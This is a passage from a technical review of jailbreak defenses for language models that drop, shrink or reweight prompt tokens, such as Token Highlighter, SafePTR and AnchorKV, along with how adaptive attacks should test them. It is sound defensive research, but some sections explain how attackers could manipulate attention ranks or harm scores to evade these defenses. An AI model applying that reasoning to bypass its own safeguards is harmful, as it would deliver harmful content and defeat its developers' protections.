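Soft removal is preferable to hard removal because the defense also alters harmless prompts. It has no threshold below which it leaves a prompt alone, so it selects a quarter of the tokens in those prompts too. In the harmless questions that Hu and colleagues display, the selected tokens are punctuation and words such as "how", "what" and "please". Deleting these tokens would remove the question word, while shrinking their embeddings preserves some of their meaning.

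In their jailbreak examples, the selected tokens mostly belong to the wrapper. With GCG, they all lie in the suffix, and with fluent rewritten prompts, they include the role-play set-up and instructions about how to begin the reply. The signal doesn't guarantee this, because the length of a gradient has no sign. A token that strongly discourages agreement can rank as high as one that encourages it, and the word that makes a request recognizably harmful might be one of the discouraging tokens.

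The main test used 100 AdvBench requests and six attacks, with the Llama Guard 2 classifier as judge. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting at once, and AIM is a handwritten role-play template. The last row is the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the tested model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. All figures are for Vicuna 7B.

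| | No defense | Token Highlighter | Random soft removal | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87% | 14% | 49% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 1% | 72% | 74% |
| PAIR | 48% | 27% | 50% | 5% |
| TAP | 63% | 38% | 55% | 18% |
| Many-shot | 66% | 0% | 29% | 59% |
| AIM | 85% | 5% | 75% | 71% |
| Average attack success | 73.0% | 14.2% | 55.0% | 41.7% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 77.2% | 69.8% | 74.3% | 21.1% |

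Random soft removal, which shrinks tokens picked by chance, is the most useful control. It shows that damaging any quarter of the prompt stops some attacks, but that on Vicuna most of the protection comes from using the gradient to choose tokens. On Llama 2 the choice of tokens barely mattered. Average attack success fell from 11.5% without a defense to 1.8% with Token Highlighter and 3.0% with random removal, and random removal had the higher win rate (77.5% against 74.7%).

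Erase-and-check did badly here, but its guarantee does not cover the form tested. Hu and colleagues let it delete one block of up to a quarter of the prompt, capped the number of prompt versions at 50, and used the protected model as the filter. The AIM template is many times longer than the request it surrounds, so deleting up to a quarter of the prompt cannot isolate the request. The low win rate comes from false alarms, since a flagged question gets no answer.

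Token Highlighter is weakest against PAIR and TAP, where more than half of the attacks that worked without the defense still worked. Both produce fluent prompts that put the request and its disguise in the same sentences, so there is less separate wrapper text to weaken.

The defense is also sensitive to β. On Vicuna, raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 improved the win rate from 69.8% to 75.1%, but it also raised average attack success from 14.2% to 46.3%, and AIM's success from 5% to 85%. Selecting more tokens only partly compensates. With three quarters of the tokens selected and β at 0.4, the win rate was 69.1%, about the same as in the main test, and average attack success was 21.0%. When Hu and colleagues adapted attacks to the defense, success rose by up to ten percentage points.

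Chen (2026), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, presents the Vicuna comparison again and calls Token Highlighter the most economical of the methods. Chen co-wrote the original paper and used the same implementations, so this is not an independent replication. The best rival is Gradient Cuff, which detects jailbreaks by how easily small random changes to a prompt's embeddings bring back a refusal. Token Highlighter's margin over it is uncertain because the Token Highlighter paper gives Gradient Cuff's average attack success as 24.3% in the text, but the six results in the full table average 40.8%.

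### Concentrating attention instead of removing tokens

Attention Sharpening came out of Hu and colleagues' work on attention slipping. It changes the temperature of the softmax, a number *T* that divides the scores before the exponential. For the current token *k* and the prompt's tokens 1 to *n*, the new weights are

$$\alpha'_{k,i} = \left(\sum_{m=1}^{n} \alpha_{k,m}\right) \cdot \frac{\exp\left(q_k \cdot k_i / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_k \cdot k_j / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}$$

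The sum in front keeps the split of attention between the prompt and the reply written so far unchanged. Setting *T* below 1 makes the weights within the prompt more unequal. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 normally receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but at *T* = 0.4 they receive about 0.92, 0.08 and 0.01.

Hu and colleagues describe two ways this could stop a jailbreak. If attention concentrates on the request, the model recognizes it and refuses. If attention concentrates on the wrapper, the model misses the request and can't fulfill it. Either outcome would count as a success for the defense, but the first restores attention to the request, while the second hides it, much as eviction does.

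The formula can't determine which one happens, because lowering the temperature widens the relative gaps between tokens' weights but never changes their order. In a hypothetical example, a 15-token request has 0.15 of a head's attention, a 60-token suffix has 0.50, and an attention sink has the remaining 0.35, with the weights even within each part. Setting *T* to 0.5 squares every weight before rescaling. The request's share rises from 30% to 36% of the suffix's, because each request token had slightly more attention than each suffix token. But the sink now takes about 96% of the total, and the request's share of the total falls from 0.15 to about 0.01.

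Hu and colleagues count the chat template as part of the prompt, and so presumably the attention sink at its start. In heads that attend mostly to the sink, sharpening would reduce attention to everything else. They measured attention on the request under Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM but don't report it for their own method, so their evidence that the method reverses attention slipping is mainly the fall in attack success.

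That fall was moderate. They collected prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking that had already succeeded, so attack success without a defense is 100% by construction. They scored the replies with HarmBench's classifier. They also adjusted Token Highlighter, with β at 0.5, to roughly match sharpening's attack success, which makes the win rates easier to compare.

| Model | Attack success, sharpening | Attack success, Token Highlighter | Win rate, no defense | Win rate, sharpening | Win rate, Token Highlighter |
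|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 76% | 79.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 64% | 79.1% | 76.0% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 28% | 86.8% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Gemma2 9B | 28% | 25% | 87.1% | 84.4% | 87.4% |
| Average | 51% | 48% | 83.2% | 80.7% | 82.9% |

About half of the jailbreaks still worked against either defense. Some of those that failed might have failed without a defense, because the models sampled their replies at random and a prompt that worked once may not work again. SmoothLLM lowered attack success further, to 29%, but its win rate was only 66.1%.

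Sharpening's practical advantage is that it needs no extra pass through the model and no extra memory. Token Highlighter needs one more forward pass and one backward pass, and Hu and colleagues estimate that the gradients double the memory required.

### Pruning tokens far from a safety instruction

In *SafePTR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied multimodal models, which convert both images and text into tokens. An attacker can put the harmful request in an image, for instance as a picture of the written words, and keep the accompanying text harmless.

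They first looked for the layers where such attacks take effect. For two or four consecutive layers at a time, they removed the internal vectors of the input that carried the attack, image or text, and let the other layers run normally. Removing the vectors in a narrow band of early-to-middle layers had by far the largest effect, reportedly cutting attack success from 67.3% to 4.2%. The band was layers 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and layers 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2.

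To choose individual tokens, SafePTR compares each one with a written instruction that asks the model to answer safely and to apologize if the content is harmful. If $v_i$ is a token's internal vector and *r* is the vector for the instruction, the distance is

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{v_i \cdot r}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The defense then works as follows:

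1. The model processes the image, the user's text and the safety instruction together as far as the vulnerable layers.
2. The defense removes the most distant 10% of the image tokens and, separately, the most distant 10% of the text tokens.
3. The remaining tokens pass through the two vulnerable layers. A parallel branch runs the same layers with nothing removed.
4. The defense rebuilds the full sequence, filling the gaps from the parallel branch, and the later layers continue with every token in place.

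The forgetting is therefore temporary. The formula for the final step fills every position and has no separate test for harm, so the pruned tokens return whether or not they were harmful, although Chen, Lyu and colleagues describe this step as restoring benign features. The method depends on the later layers being less vulnerable.

The results are the strongest of the five defenses. The table gives attack success on two sets of image-based attacks, with GPT-4 as judge.

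| Model | FigStep, no defense | FigStep, SafePTR | MM-SafetyBench, no defense | MM-SafetyBench, SafePTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51.0% | 1.6% | 52.3% | 1.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 53.4% | 3.6% | 44.7% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 54.4% | 0.4% | 59.4% | 3.5% |

On JailbreakV-28K, which pairs text attacks with images, the attack success rate against LLaVA fell from 51.7% to 0.9%, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Pruning with restoration did not make LLaVA less useful. Its score on MM-Vet, a test of visual reasoning, was 30.3 without the defense, 24.5 with pruning alone, and 32.3 with both pruning and restoration. The time per query rose from 3.52 to 3.67 seconds.

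Chen, Lyu and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their results. They attribute jailbreaks to the fewer than 1% of tokens whose distance exceeds a threshold. In LLaVA the share was about 0.6% on both test sets (in DeepSeek-VL2 it was above 1%). If those tokens were the cause, pruning the most distant 2.5% should remove nearly all of them and stop the attacks. Yet pruning 2.5% only reduced attack success on FigStep from 51.0% to 39.4%. Reducing it to 4.2% required pruning 5% of tokens, and the standard setting of 10% removes more than ten tokens for every one above the threshold.

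Harmless tokens can also be far from a safety instruction. In an example that the paper maps token by token, the distant tokens included armed figures and smoke, but also several patches of plain background. Chen, Lyu and colleagues suggest that attention sinks may be involved. If so, pruning could work partly by disturbing how the two layers distribute attention, and not by hiding a harmful idea. A control that removed a random 10% of tokens in the same layers, like the one for Token Highlighter, would help distinguish these explanations.

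SafePTR also prunes a fixed share of tokens, so a harmless photograph loses the same share as an attack. The restoration step limits the damage, but pruning 40% of the tokens still reduced LLaVA's score on MME, a broader test of image understanding, from 1,504 to 1,402. The vulnerable layers also have to be found separately for each model.

### Penalizing keys that point in a harmful direction

AnchorKV is the only one of these defenses that also saves memory. Ni and Lao published it in June 2026 as a modification of FastKV. It changes only the score used to choose which tokens pass beyond layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted a signal other than attention rank because an attacker can manipulate that rank.

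Their signal resembles the refusal direction but comes from the key vectors, which are what a cache stores. The harmful examples are AdvBench requests. For the harmless ones, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each request so that it kept its wording and length as far as possible but had an innocent purpose, and Ni and Lao checked the results by hand. This pairing matters, since otherwise the direction might capture a difference in style. For each prompt *p* of $L_p$ tokens they average the layer's keys, and the anchor *v* is the difference between the two class averages:

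$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{L_p}\sum_{t=1}^{L_p} K_t(p), \qquad v = \bar{\phi}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\phi}_{\text{harmless}}$$

All of this happens once, before the model goes into use. When a new prompt arrives, each token's harm score is the component of its key along the anchor, averaged over the *H* key-value heads:

$$h_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} K_t^{(j)} \cdot \frac{v^{(j)}}{\lVert v^{(j)} \rVert}$$

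In a test on 104 harmful and 104 harmless prompts, with the score averaged over each prompt, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time. The separation was much weaker in early layers and strongest around layers 15 and 18. Every average was negative, so a threshold of zero could not separate the classes. Ni and Lao instead set the threshold θ midway between the two class medians, at about −0.99.

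The attention score $a_t$ that FastKV gives to a token then loses a penalty:

$$\text{score}_t = a_t - \lambda \, \bar{a} \, \tilde{h}_t, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = \max(h_t - \theta,\, 0)$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average attention score in the prompt and λ sets the strength of the penalty, with λ = 0 giving exactly FastKV. Suppose the average is 0.01, and a token has an attention score of 0.012 and a harm score 0.3 above the threshold. With λ = 1 its attention score drops to 0.009, and with λ = 10 it drops to −0.018, below every token without a penalty.

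The penalty is zero for the first four tokens because they act as attention sinks. It is also zero for the 30% of tokens with the highest attention scores, so that it can't remove the main content of the prompt. The last few tokens are always kept, as in FastKV.

The 30% exemption seems inconsistent with the results. A penalty can only move tokens down, and the exempt tokens already rank highest. If FastKV lets 25% of the tokens through, exempt tokens fill every place assigned by rank, so changing λ doesn't change the selection. The penalty can have an effect only if the retention rate is higher or the exemption smaller. Ni and Lao state a rate of 25% for their comparison with the full cache but give no other rate for the penalty tests, so the settings behind the following figures are unclear.

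Those tests used AdvPrompter on the AdvBench test split, with a single random seed and keyword matching as the judge. LongBench scores are averages over 16 tasks. Without compression, the average was 49.23.

| Penalty strength λ | Attack success | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 0.68 | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 47.55 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47.48 |
| 3 | 0.13–0.17 | 47.21 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 46.57 |
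| 30 | 0.13–0.17 | 45.61 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 44.81 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 43.68 |

Attack success stays low from λ = 1 to λ = 30, so λ doesn't need precise tuning. At λ = 10 the penalty lowers the LongBench average by 1.07 points, on top of the 1.59 that FastKV had already lost. Some tasks lose more. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions draw on several documents, the score fell from 46.48 under FastKV to 42.45 at λ = 10. Code completion fell from 60.00 to 57.48 at λ = 10 and to 43.60 at λ = 300. λ = 1 looks like the better choice, with nearly the same attack success and a loss of only 0.16 points.

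The measured rebound at high strengths is clear, since 0.55 is far above 0.13. The evidence that λ = 300 is worse than no penalty is weaker, because the gap between 0.78 and 0.68 is only about ten prompts out of 104 and could be due to chance. Template-mode regression may also inflate the count, since keyword matching can score irrelevant stock text as a success.

The judge can also err in the other direction. Chen points out that keyword matching may miss a jailbreak when the model complies in an apologetic tone. The evidence for AnchorKV comes from one model and one attack method, and the anchor comes from AdvBench, which also supplied the test requests. Ni and Lao acknowledge this overlap and propose testing on other collections.

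The 99.6% validation figure is for averages over whole prompts, but the method penalizes single tokens. An average can separate two classes very well even if most individual tokens carry little information. The anchor also comes from plain requests, but wrapper text in front of a request can change the request's keys.

### Request or wrapper text

These defenses can't be ranked by attack success because the tests used different models, attacks and judges. Comparing what they target and how they affect harmless prompts is more informative.

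| Defense | Aims to remove | Effect on an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Wrapper text, for the filter's benefit | None, unless the filter flags a shortened version and rejects the prompt |
| Token Highlighter | Wrapper text | A quarter of the embeddings shrink |
| Attention Sharpening | The imbalance between request and wrapper | Attention narrows to fewer tokens |
| SafePTR | Harmful tokens, for two layers | A tenth of the tokens vanish for two layers |
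| AnchorKV | Harmful tokens, from the upper layers | Tokens with harmful-looking keys lose rank |

A defense that removes the jailbreak wrapper needs another way to detect the bare request. Erase-and-check uses its filter, while Token Highlighter relies on the model's own refusal training, so Token Highlighter, like RobustKV, would fail on a model that no longer refuses. Hiding the request avoids that dependence, but only if the defense hides enough of it.

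The two approaches also fail ordinary users in different ways. Token Highlighter tends to weaken the words that specify what kind of answer the user wants. AnchorKV is more likely to drop words that name a sensitive subject, so a pharmacist's question about lethal doses or a programmer's question about a security flaw may lose its most important words. LongBench is a poor test of this because its tasks mostly involve general documents and code.

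Encoded requests would be difficult for both defenses. A ciphered request contains no plainly harmful words, so its key vectors may not line up with an anchor built from readable English, and it may not have a separate wrapper. Hu and colleagues and Ni and Lao tested their defenses only on attacks that leave the request in readable language.

A defense that exposes the request should produce refusals, while one that hides it should produce harmless answers to some other question. AnchorKV is meant to hide the request, yet it apparently produced refusals. Its attack success of 0.13 under keyword matching means that 87% of the replies contained a refusal phrase. The model evidently still recognized harm, perhaps because the tokens that passed layer 15 already contained information from those that didn't, or because the penalty removed more of the wrapper than of the request. Ni and Lao do not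 report which tokens the penalty removed. Counting how many came from the wrapper and how many from the request would show whether AnchorKV hides the request at all.

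## Whether attackers can shape the importance scores

A defense that ranks tokens computes the ranking from the prompt, most of which the attacker writes. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore look for wording that makes the defense drop the wrong tokens. Erase-and-check largely avoids this problem because it doesn't rank tokens, and its guarantee covers every addition up to the maximum length. RobustKV has no such guarantee, but the RobustKV paper argues that an attacker who keeps the harmful request from being evicted will then have to overcome the model's refusal training.

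### The evasiveness dilemma

According to Ni and Lao, the RobustKV paper calls this trade-off the "evasiveness dilemma". A request that receives little attention gets past refusal training but ranks low, so RobustKV evicts it. A request that receives a lot of attention survives eviction, but then the model should recognize it and refuse. Hu and colleagues rely on the same two outcomes in Attention Sharpening, where the model either recognizes the request or stops attending to it.

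The ten-token prompt used earlier to illustrate RobustKV shows the tradeoff the attacker faces. Its three request tokens score 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, and its lowest wrapper tokens score 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10. Evicting 20% removes two request tokens. Suppose the attacker raises the request's scores to 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. RobustKV then evicts two wrapper tokens instead, which may weaken the disguise. The whole request survives, but its total score rises from 0.15 to 0.33. Because the ten scores now add up to 1.18 and attention weights must sum to one, the request's final share is about 0.28.

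To see what the argument assumes, let *A* be the request's share of attention. Let *c* be the smallest share at which enough of the request survives eviction for the model to answer it, and *r* the share at which the model refuses. An attack can succeed only if

$$c \le A < r$$

The dilemma holds only if *c* is at least as large as *r*, which leaves the attacker no room. In the example, all three request tokens survive once each scores above 0.09, so *c* for the whole request is about 0.24 after rescaling. The example does not determine *r*. The dilemma holds if the model refuses once the request has 0.2 of the attention, but if it refuses only at 0.4, an attacker can aim for the range between 0.24 and 0.4. Both *c* and *r* also depend on the wrapper, so measuring them on existing jailbreaks does not show what would happen with a wrapper written to defeat RobustKV.

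### Where the dilemma can fail

A token's rank also depends on the other tokens' scores, so the request can move up without gaining any attention. Suppose the request in the example keeps its 0.15 and the wrapper keeps its 0.85, but two of the wrapper tokens score only 0.02 and 0.03. RobustKV evicts those two because they now rank last, and the request survives with the same attention as before. A rule that evicts a fixed share of the prompt will always remove some tokens, whether or not they belong to the request.

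The observation that request tokens rank low in successful jailbreaks comes from attacks whose designers had no reason to consider ranks, so it may not hold for future attacks. A fixed cutoff would at least keep or drop each token regardless of its rank. But attention weights get smaller as prompts get longer, so a cutoff that suits a short question would drop much of a long document.

The link between attention and refusal is also looser than the argument assumes. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) summarizes the finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single refusal direction drives refusal in 13 chat models, and that GCG suffixes work by suppressing it. Attention to a harmful request and the wrapper around it both influence that direction. A wrapper that suppresses the direction strongly enough raises *r*, so the model may comply even when it attends heavily to the request.

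The study of Llama 3 70B described earlier supports the same conclusion. It found that a jailbreak template suppressed particular attention heads without erasing the model's representation of harm. An eviction score may combine attention from many heads and tokens, while refusal may depend on a few heads at the end of the prompt. A request could then score high enough to be kept but still have little effect on those heads.

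The dilemma has more support for optimized suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG attacks almost always failed once they stopped the suffix from influencing the chat markers before the reply. Hu and colleagues found that attention on the request fell as these attacks began to succeed. An attacker who restores that attention may well bring back the refusal. But both findings describe attacks on undefended models, and neither gives a value for *r*.

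The dilemma also doesn't apply to tokens that a policy keeps regardless of their score. SnapKV and FastKV always keep the end of the prompt, so a request there survives even if it receives no attention, which makes *c* zero. In-context attacks may already benefit from this under SnapKV, although nobody adapted them to it. Developers can't simply remove this protection, since Garcia found that all seven eviction policies collapsed without it at small cache sizes. RobustKV, as Ni and Lao describe it, ranks every token and evicts far fewer, so it is less exposed than a defense built on heavy compression.

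Attention-based pruning can also fail simply because malicious entries have high attention scores. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that RobustKV kept the malicious entries of a different kind of cache attack for this reason. That attack changed the model's answers to ordinary questions, so the attacker had no refusal to avoid and faced no dilemma.

Overall, the dilemma is a plausible obstacle for some attacks, especially optimized suffixes, but nothing guarantees it.

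### Gradient mismatch

Compression can also stop GCG through what Ma and colleagues call "gradient mismatch". The attacker tunes a suffix on a model with a full cache, but the suffix has to work on a model with a compressed one. A small change in a token's score usually has no effect until the score crosses the cutoff and the token is evicted. Gradients describe the effect of small, smooth changes, and gradients from the uncompressed model contain no information about these evictions.

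As evidence, Ma and colleagues show a search that converges on the full model. They say that this would normally guarantee a jailbreak but that the attack fails under compression. Their own results are less clear-cut. On Llama 2, GCG failed on nearly half of the requests even with the full cache, so convergence did not guarantee a jailbreak there. On Vicuna, most suffixes still worked under SnapKV.

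Other forms of compression disrupted the suffixes to very different degrees. CAM, which merges tokens, reduced GCG's success on Vicuna to 32% with 64 cache entries but only to 74% with 128. On Llama 2, storing the cache at eight bits per number, a mild change that evicts nothing, reduced GCG's success from 54% to 44%, a difference of five requests out of 50. These results suggest that many suffixes are fragile and stop working when the model changes.

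A fragile suffix is weak evidence of a robust model. Let $a_0$ be an attack tuned on the uncompressed model, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all attacks the attacker can afford to try, including $a_0$. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{compressed}}(a_0) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \, \text{ASR}_{\text{compressed}}(a)$$

Ma and colleagues measured the success rate of attacks that were not tuned on the compressed model. Robustness depends on the success rate of attacks that are, which could be only slightly higher or close to 100%. They report no such attack, so their experiment doesn't show how large the gap is.

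Research on image classifiers gives a reason to expect a large gap. Tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and attackers find these changes by following gradients. Some defenses added a processing step that made the gradients useless, so the standard attacks failed. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this effect "obfuscated gradients" and showed that it gave a false sense of security, because attackers could still fool the classifiers by approximating the missing gradients or searching in another way. Nasr and colleagues cite this work in a short history of the field, in which variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences.

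Eviction has the same kind of discrete step, so it can hide a weakness in the same way. Attackers on language models also depend less on gradients. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on these models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. PAIR and TAP already work this way and need only the target's replies, which are as easy to get from a compressed model as from an uncompressed one.

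Gradient mismatch may still help in practice, because an attacker who prepares a suffix on a public model will fail more often against a service whose compression policy they do not know. But this protection depends on the attacker not knowing the policy or not having access to it, and a determined attacker can often learn the policy or gain access.

### Token Highlighter against adaptive attacks

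Token Highlighter is the clearest case of developers adaptively attacking their own token-weakening defense. Hu and colleagues adapted two attacks, GCG and TAP. In the GCG version, the attacker had full knowledge of the defense and evaluated every candidate suffix after Token Highlighter had chosen tokens and shrunk their embeddings. In the TAP version, the attacker sent prompts to the defended model and used the replies to improve them. The judge was Llama Guard 2, as in their main experiments.

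The last column gives approximate success rates for the adaptive attacks, calculated by adding the reported increases over the ordinary attacks to the earlier results.

| Model and attack | No defense | Token Highlighter, ordinary attack | Increase when adaptive | Token Highlighter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 87% | 14% | 10 points | about 24% |
| Vicuna, TAP | 63% | 38% | 4 points | about 42% |
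| Llama 2, GCG | 50% | 1% | 2 points | about 3% |
| Llama 2, TAP | 0% | 1% | 1 point | about 2% |

Hu and colleagues call the increases minor, which is true relative to GCG's success without a defense. Adaptive GCG succeeded on the defended Vicuna far less often than GCG did on the undefended model. But it succeeded about 70% more often than non-adaptive GCG did against the same defense. The results for TAP on Llama 2 are barely informative, because TAP failed there even without a defense.

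This test is much better than reusing old prompts, because the search ran through the defense. But it has the same problem that image researchers encountered. Token Highlighter picks the top quarter of tokens, which is another discrete choice, and changing one word can change which tokens it picks. The algorithm Hu and colleagues give for adaptive GCG still uses gradients to propose changes and has no step for handling that choice. A small increase in attack success could therefore result from either a poor search or a strong defense.

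The adaptive version of TAP has a different weakness. As described, it differs from ordinary TAP only in that it targets the defended model. The language model that writes the prompts receives the defended model's replies, but the description includes no step that tells it how Token Highlighter selects tokens. A person who knew the method would probably try attacks that this language model has no reason to try.

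Hu and colleagues also adapted only two of their six attacks. One of the other four, the AIM role-play template, rarely succeeded on Vicuna but usually did when the embeddings shrank slightly less. This suggests that many failed attacks were close to succeeding, and an adaptive attacker would look for the small improvement they needed.

Keeping details of the defense secret would probably not help much. Token Highlighter measures each token's influence on one fixed sentence of agreement, which a developer could hide. But the defense worked about equally well on Vicuna when Hu and colleagues replaced that sentence with two other phrases, with average attack success of 14.3% and 14.5%, compared with 14.2% for the original. An attacker who guessed the wrong phrase might therefore still get a good estimate of which tokens the defense will weaken, although nobody has tested this.

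### Adaptive attacks on other kinds of defense

Nasr and colleagues' October 2025 study is the broadest evidence on adaptive attacks, but none of the twelve defenses they tested drops tokens from the context. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

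They used four kinds of attack. One follows gradients, one trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success, one repeatedly varies the most promising prompts, and the fourth relies on people. For each defense they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

| Approach | Defenses | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
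| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% and 95% |

(The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as without a defense.)

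Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching allowed as little as 1% of those in a standard test set, and MetaSecAlign allowed 2%. The success rates come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the twelve defenses.

MELON illustrates how much the attacker's knowledge matters. It runs the model a second time without the user's instructions and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Both attacks can be called "adaptive", since the term covers optimizing against a defended model with or without an understanding of the defense.

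In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, people did better than the automated search. On a subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. A person may therefore be able to break a defense even when an automated test fails to.

Token dropping will not necessarily fail as well. If RobustKV really deletes the request, no clever wording elsewhere can supply the missing information, whereas a filter that makes a mistake leaves the complete request for the model to answer. But the attacker can still influence whether the deletion happens, and the results on filters are a reasonable guide to that because both defenses compute a score from the attacker's text and act on it.

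In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small component that strengthens or weakens the output of selected attention heads while the model reads the prompt, without dropping any tokens. After training on 120 examples, the defense rejected between 97% and 100% of 2,115 unseen harmful prompts on Llama 3.1, a DeepSeek model, OpenChat and Vicuna, although Llama 3.1 rejected 87% even without it. The prompts came from nine kinds of attack, six of which were absent from the training data. This is evidence that the defense generalizes, but it doesn't replace an adaptive test, because a prompt can be unfamiliar to a defense without having been written to defeat it.

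### AnchorKV and a signal other than attention

Ni and Lao say that AnchorKV is not subject to the evasiveness dilemma because it computes its harm score from key vectors rather than attention rank. They present this as an advantage, which is slightly odd, because the dilemma is an obstacle for the attacker. If it holds, a defense that is not subject to it loses the protection it provides.

Their point is presumably that an attacker who can manipulate attention should not be able to control which tokens the defense drops. That would be a real improvement, but attention still has a large role in the published rule. Although the harm score is independent of attention, the 30% of tokens with the highest attention scores are exempt from the harm penalty, so a request token with enough attention escapes the penalty however harmful its key looks.

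An attacker might also change the harm score. A key depends on the token and the text before it, and the attacker writes both. On the test prompts, the median harm score was about −0.66 for harmful requests and −1.32 for harmless ones, with the threshold at about −0.99. A typical harmful request is only 0.33 above the threshold. The two groups' averages were 3.84 standard deviations apart in the validation data, so 0.33 is roughly two standard deviations within a group.

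Ordinary harmful requests seldom differ that much from one another, so the score separates the two groups well. But an attacker can search for an unusual request. Ni and Lao report no attack aimed at the anchor, so we don't know how hard that search would be. Their penalty tests used AdvPrompter with Mistral NeMo writing the prompts, so the low success rates show how AnchorKV performs against an attacker who ignores its harm score.

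Defenses that use similar signals have a mixed record. Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield, which detects jailbreaks from directions in the model's internal vectors, and raised attack success on Llama 3 8B to as much as 53.4% in settings where JBShield's developers had reported 0%. Derya and Sunar's replacement compares readings from several layers and token positions. It limited an attacker with full knowledge of the defense to a 7% success rate, at 13 times the computation.

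AnchorKV uses one direction at one layer, so the result for JBShield seems the closer parallel. The 7% for the replacement is encouraging, but the same people designed both the replacement and the attack on it. Ni and Lao suggest using several anchors to improve accuracy, which might also make the signal harder to evade.

AnchorKV could conceivably create its own dilemma for attackers, since rewording a request until its keys look harmless might also remove the information the model needs to answer it. An experiment could test this by comparing the harm scores of reworded requests with how well the model still answers them. The high accuracy on ordinary prompts doesn't show it, because those prompts don't include requests reworded to avoid the anchor.

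### What an adequate test would involve

The attacker in such a test should know the defense's scoring rule, what share of tokens it drops, which positions it protects, if any, and where in the computation it acts. If the model is open, the attacker should also have its parameters. Tests that give the attacker less access are a useful addition, since a customer of a commercial service sees only the replies, but they measure how well the defense works while its details stay secret.

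Every candidate prompt should go through the complete defended system, including the ranking, the removal and any recomputation of the cache. At least one attack should work without gradients, because the choice of tokens is discrete. If a search with full access does worse than one that sees only the replies, the extra information, such as the gradient, has misled it, and its failure is weak evidence that the defense works.

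Two controls would show whether the search works. It should succeed often against the undefended model, so TAP on Llama 2 isn't a useful test because it rarely succeeds there even without a defense. It should also succeed just as often when the developers set the defense to have no effect, for instance by setting Token Highlighter's shrinkage factor to 1 or keeping every token in the cache.

The number of queries matters as much as the attack method. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG normally uses 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a single 20-token suffix. Researchers should report attack success as a function of the number of queries and continue the attack until success levels off. From a single success rate after a short search, readers can't tell a strong defense from one that takes a little longer to break.

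A defense can also add computation to each query. Token Highlighter requires an extra forward and backward pass for every candidate, which slows an attacker by a roughly constant factor. This helps somewhat against casual misuse. However, Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should not count as computationally secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. By that standard, even a thirteenfold increase in computation may not be enough.

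The judge should decide whether the reply answers the harmful request, which rules out keyword matching. Nasr and colleagues warn that safety classifiers can also be manipulated, so if the judge is a model, a search that uses its scores may find prompts that fool it but produce nothing harmful. One remedy is to guide the search with one judge, score the final replies with another, and have people read at least a sample.

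A low success rate is imprecise when measured on few requests. If no attack succeeds on 50 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 requests, the limit is about 3%. Ma and colleagues used 50 requests, Hu and colleagues 100, and Ni and Lao 104, so small differences between settings in these studies may be due to chance.

Developers should fix the defense's settings before the attack and measure ordinary usefulness at the same settings. Hu and colleagues tested Token Highlighter on Vicuna with Self Reminder, a system prompt that reminds the model to answer responsibly. Stronger shrinkage (a factor of 0.3) gave an average attack success of 2.3% and a win rate of 53.6%, while weaker shrinkage (0.5) gave an attack success of 36.2% and a win rate of 65.3%. Neither setting achieved both the lower attack success and the higher win rate, so combining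 the best figure from each would misrepresent the defense. Ni and Lao report LongBench scores at each penalty strength, which makes the trade-off visible, but an adaptive attacker might change the attack success at each strength.

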